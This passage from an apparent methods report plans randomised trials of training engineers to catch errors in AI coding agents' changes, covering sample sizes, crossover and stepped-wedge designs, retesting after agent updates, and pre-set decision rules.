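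To count false alarms, the organisers also need changes they know are sound. They can pick 40 of each engineer's live changes at random and have two other people check them thoroughly, without seeing the engineer's verdict.

Someone who doesn't know which group an engineer was in should then read her comments. An engineer who rejects the invoice change because of a variable name hasn't found the midnight bug, but her response still counts as a rejection when calculating *d′*. So the trial should report separately how often the comment named the real fault.

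The scoring itself needs testing. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared versions of an AI code-review system and discovered that people scoring the first runs by hand had counted findings in four empty answers. Kwon rebuilt the scoring and tried it on known cases before using it. The new scoring rejected all 12 invented findings and kept 11 of 12 real ones.

### How many reviewers it takes

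Suppose the organisers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in hits from 50 to 65 per cent, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. If every seeded error is independent, the number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35] / 0.15² ≈ 167

Each engineer's results won't be independent, because a careful engineer will catch many errors and a careless one few. If each engineer sees *m* errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between her results on any two of them, the number of results needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The trial then needs about 467 results, or 47 engineers, per group.

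| Seeded errors per reviewer | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 47 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 37 |

Testing each person on more errors soon stops helping, and could never bring the number of people needed below 34. Testing everyone before training helps more. If scores before and after training correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the first score reduces the number needed by a quarter, from 47 to about 35.

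The factorial part of the trial needs 47 people on each side of a comparison. Each side combines two of the four groups, so groups of 24, or 96 people in total, are enough to test turns and critiques separately. Comparing turns directly with documentation takes 47 people in each of those two groups, assuming a gap of 15 points. Documentation will probably do some good, so the gap may be smaller. Detecting a difference between 57.5 per cent and 65 per cent would take about 185 reviewers per group.

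A change in *d′* is harder to detect than a change in hits, because the false-alarm rate adds its own noise. Suppose each reviewer also judges 40 sound changes, and false-alarm rates differ between reviewers as much as hit rates do but independently of them. Detecting the same improvement would then take about 116 reviewers per group if false alarms stayed at 10 per cent. The real number is probably lower, because strict reviewers tend to score high on both rates, which partly cancels out in *d′*, but companies would need to run a pilot to find out. Those that can't recruit that many people could make hits the main measure and decide in advance how far false alarms may rise.

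A trial samples errors as well as engineers. If every engineer sees the same ten errors, a gain might reflect a lesson that happened to fit three of them. Kwon ran each system three times on eight pieces of code with planted defects. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, which gives *p* = 0.017 if all the runs are independent. Treating the eight pieces of code as the sample instead gave *p* = 0.0625. A trial should draw each engineer's ten errors from a pool of sixty or more, and its analysis should allow for differences between errors as well as between engineers.

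### What twelve engineers can find out

A trial with twelve engineers can't show on its own whether swapping works. If six take turns and six don't, the chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent is about one in six. To be detected reliably, the rise would have to be from 50 to about 87 per cent.

A crossover trial can get more from a small group by having each person spend one period with the training and another without it. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences between people don't affect the result. But an engineer who learns in March that refunds depend on the invoice date will still know it in April, when she is supposed to be untrained. McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, say the design doesn't suit treatments with lasting effects, such as training meant to change clinicians' practice. *Designing a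 stepped wedge trial* makes the same point about health staff, who can't be "untrained". The simplest fix is to ignore the data from the second period, but *Fatigue may improve equally after balance and endurance training in multiple sclerosis*, a crossover trial of exercise, notes that this would probably leave such a small trial with too few people.

Gains in attention are different because they don't last. In the simulator experiments in Morrison's 1993 collection, the benefit of ten minutes at the controls faded over about half an hour, so the twelve engineers could run a crossover trial of the ten-minute turns. Each day, a computer would randomly assign each engineer's review block to start with either a turn or ten more minutes of reviewing. With an average of one seeded error per block, the trial would need about 334 blocks, which would take the team just under six weeks at 60 blocks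 a week. The number of errors in a block should vary from zero to two, because engineers who expect only one will stop looking once they find it. The trial would show whether a turn improves the reviews that follow it that day, but it wouldn't measure the effect of knowledge that builds up over months, because that knowledge would improve reviews on days with and without a turn.

To measure lasting effects, companies have to pool their engineers. Eight companies with twelve engineers each would supply the 96 people for the factorial part. Randomising engineers within each company is better than giving whole companies one kind of training, because companies differ in their code, agents and habits. But colleagues talk to each other, and if everyone reads the full-swap group's notes on what it learned, the groups will converge. Those notes should therefore stay private until the last test.

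Companies that want everyone trained in the end could use a stepped wedge trial. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that all teams in this design start without the training, then adopt it at regular intervals in random order. However, more people have the training later in the trial, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of training. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* says that controlling for this is essential. The problem is severe with AI agents, since an update in month four would arrive just as most teams were finishing their training. A trial that runs all its groups side by side is less affected, because the update reaches every group at once.

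### Testing again later, and after an update

The first test after training should come within a week or two, and the second, using new errors, about three months later. The later result should decide whether the programme continues, because a company pays for reviews all year.

Updating an agent can undo some of what people have learned about it, even when the update makes the agent better. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had online workers decide 150 times whether to accept an AI's answer or work out the right one at some cost. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and workers could learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through, some workers got a new version that was right 85 per cent of the time but made new kinds of mistake. They did worse than workers who kept the old version, because they had to learn the new version's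 weaknesses. Updates that added no new mistakes improved results.

Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the old agent fixes 80 of 100 past bugs and the new one fixes 85, including 72 of the original 80, the score is 72/80, or 0.9. The new agent is better overall, but engineers most need to see the eight bugs it fails on that they had learned to trust the old one to fix.

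People don't reliably notice when an update has made things worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a simple game and then judged whether its update had helped. People who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected recognised a harmful update 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for those who watched them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. So after an update, the company should run both versions of its agent on the old bugs and show engineers the biggest differences.

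Some changes to AI systems are not clearly announced. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day for a month. One chatbot's answers changed all at once after a switch that users saw mainly as a renamed option. Running the coding agent on the same twenty past bugs every week would give the company a chance of noticing such a change.

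A trial can measure how much of people's knowledge still applies after an update by asking them for forecasts about the new version before anyone explains what has changed. Suppose the full-swap group's adjusted forecasting score falls from 0.33 with the old agent to 0.05 with the new one. That would mean most of what those engineers knew about the agent applied only to the old version. If the group still catches more seeded errors than the others, the engineers also learned something from the training about the code, which an update to the agent doesn't change. They should then spend an hour studying the biggest differences between the versions and take both tests again. If that restores their scores, the company needs only a short refresher after each update.

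### Decisions to write down first

After twelve weeks of work, almost any result can look like a reason to carry on. The companies should agree on the decisions before the first test and give a dated copy to someone outside the trial. These are examples, and the thresholds should depend on how much harm a missed bug does compared with a needless rejection:

| Result at three months | Decision |
|---|---|
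| Hits rise by 10 points more with turns than without, the difference is significant, and false alarms rise by no more than 3 points | Continue the turns |
| Hits and false alarms both rise, and *d′* doesn't | Stop the turns, and ask for stricter reviews if the company wants them |
| Forecasts improve but hits don't | Keep the forecasts and comparisons, and drop the hand-written fixes |
| Documentation or drills come within 3 points of the turns, and the range of uncertainty rules out a gap of 10 | Switch to whichever takes fewer hours |
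| The range of uncertainty includes both no effect and a gain of 10 points | Recruit more reviewers before deciding |

The critiques need their own version of these rules, because one half of the swap may work without the other. A trial can also stop one half early and continue with the other. Kahan and colleagues add that the comparison for the stopped half should exclude people who join after that point, since they were never randomised for it.

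The companies should check early results only for harm. If they test for success five times at even intervals and stop the first time *p* falls below 0.05, they will declare a useless programme successful about 14 per cent of the time. One early check, at six weeks, is enough. The companies might agree to suspend the turns if false alarms have doubled, if the review queue has grown by more than a week, or if a quarter of the engineers assigned to write fixes have stopped doing so.
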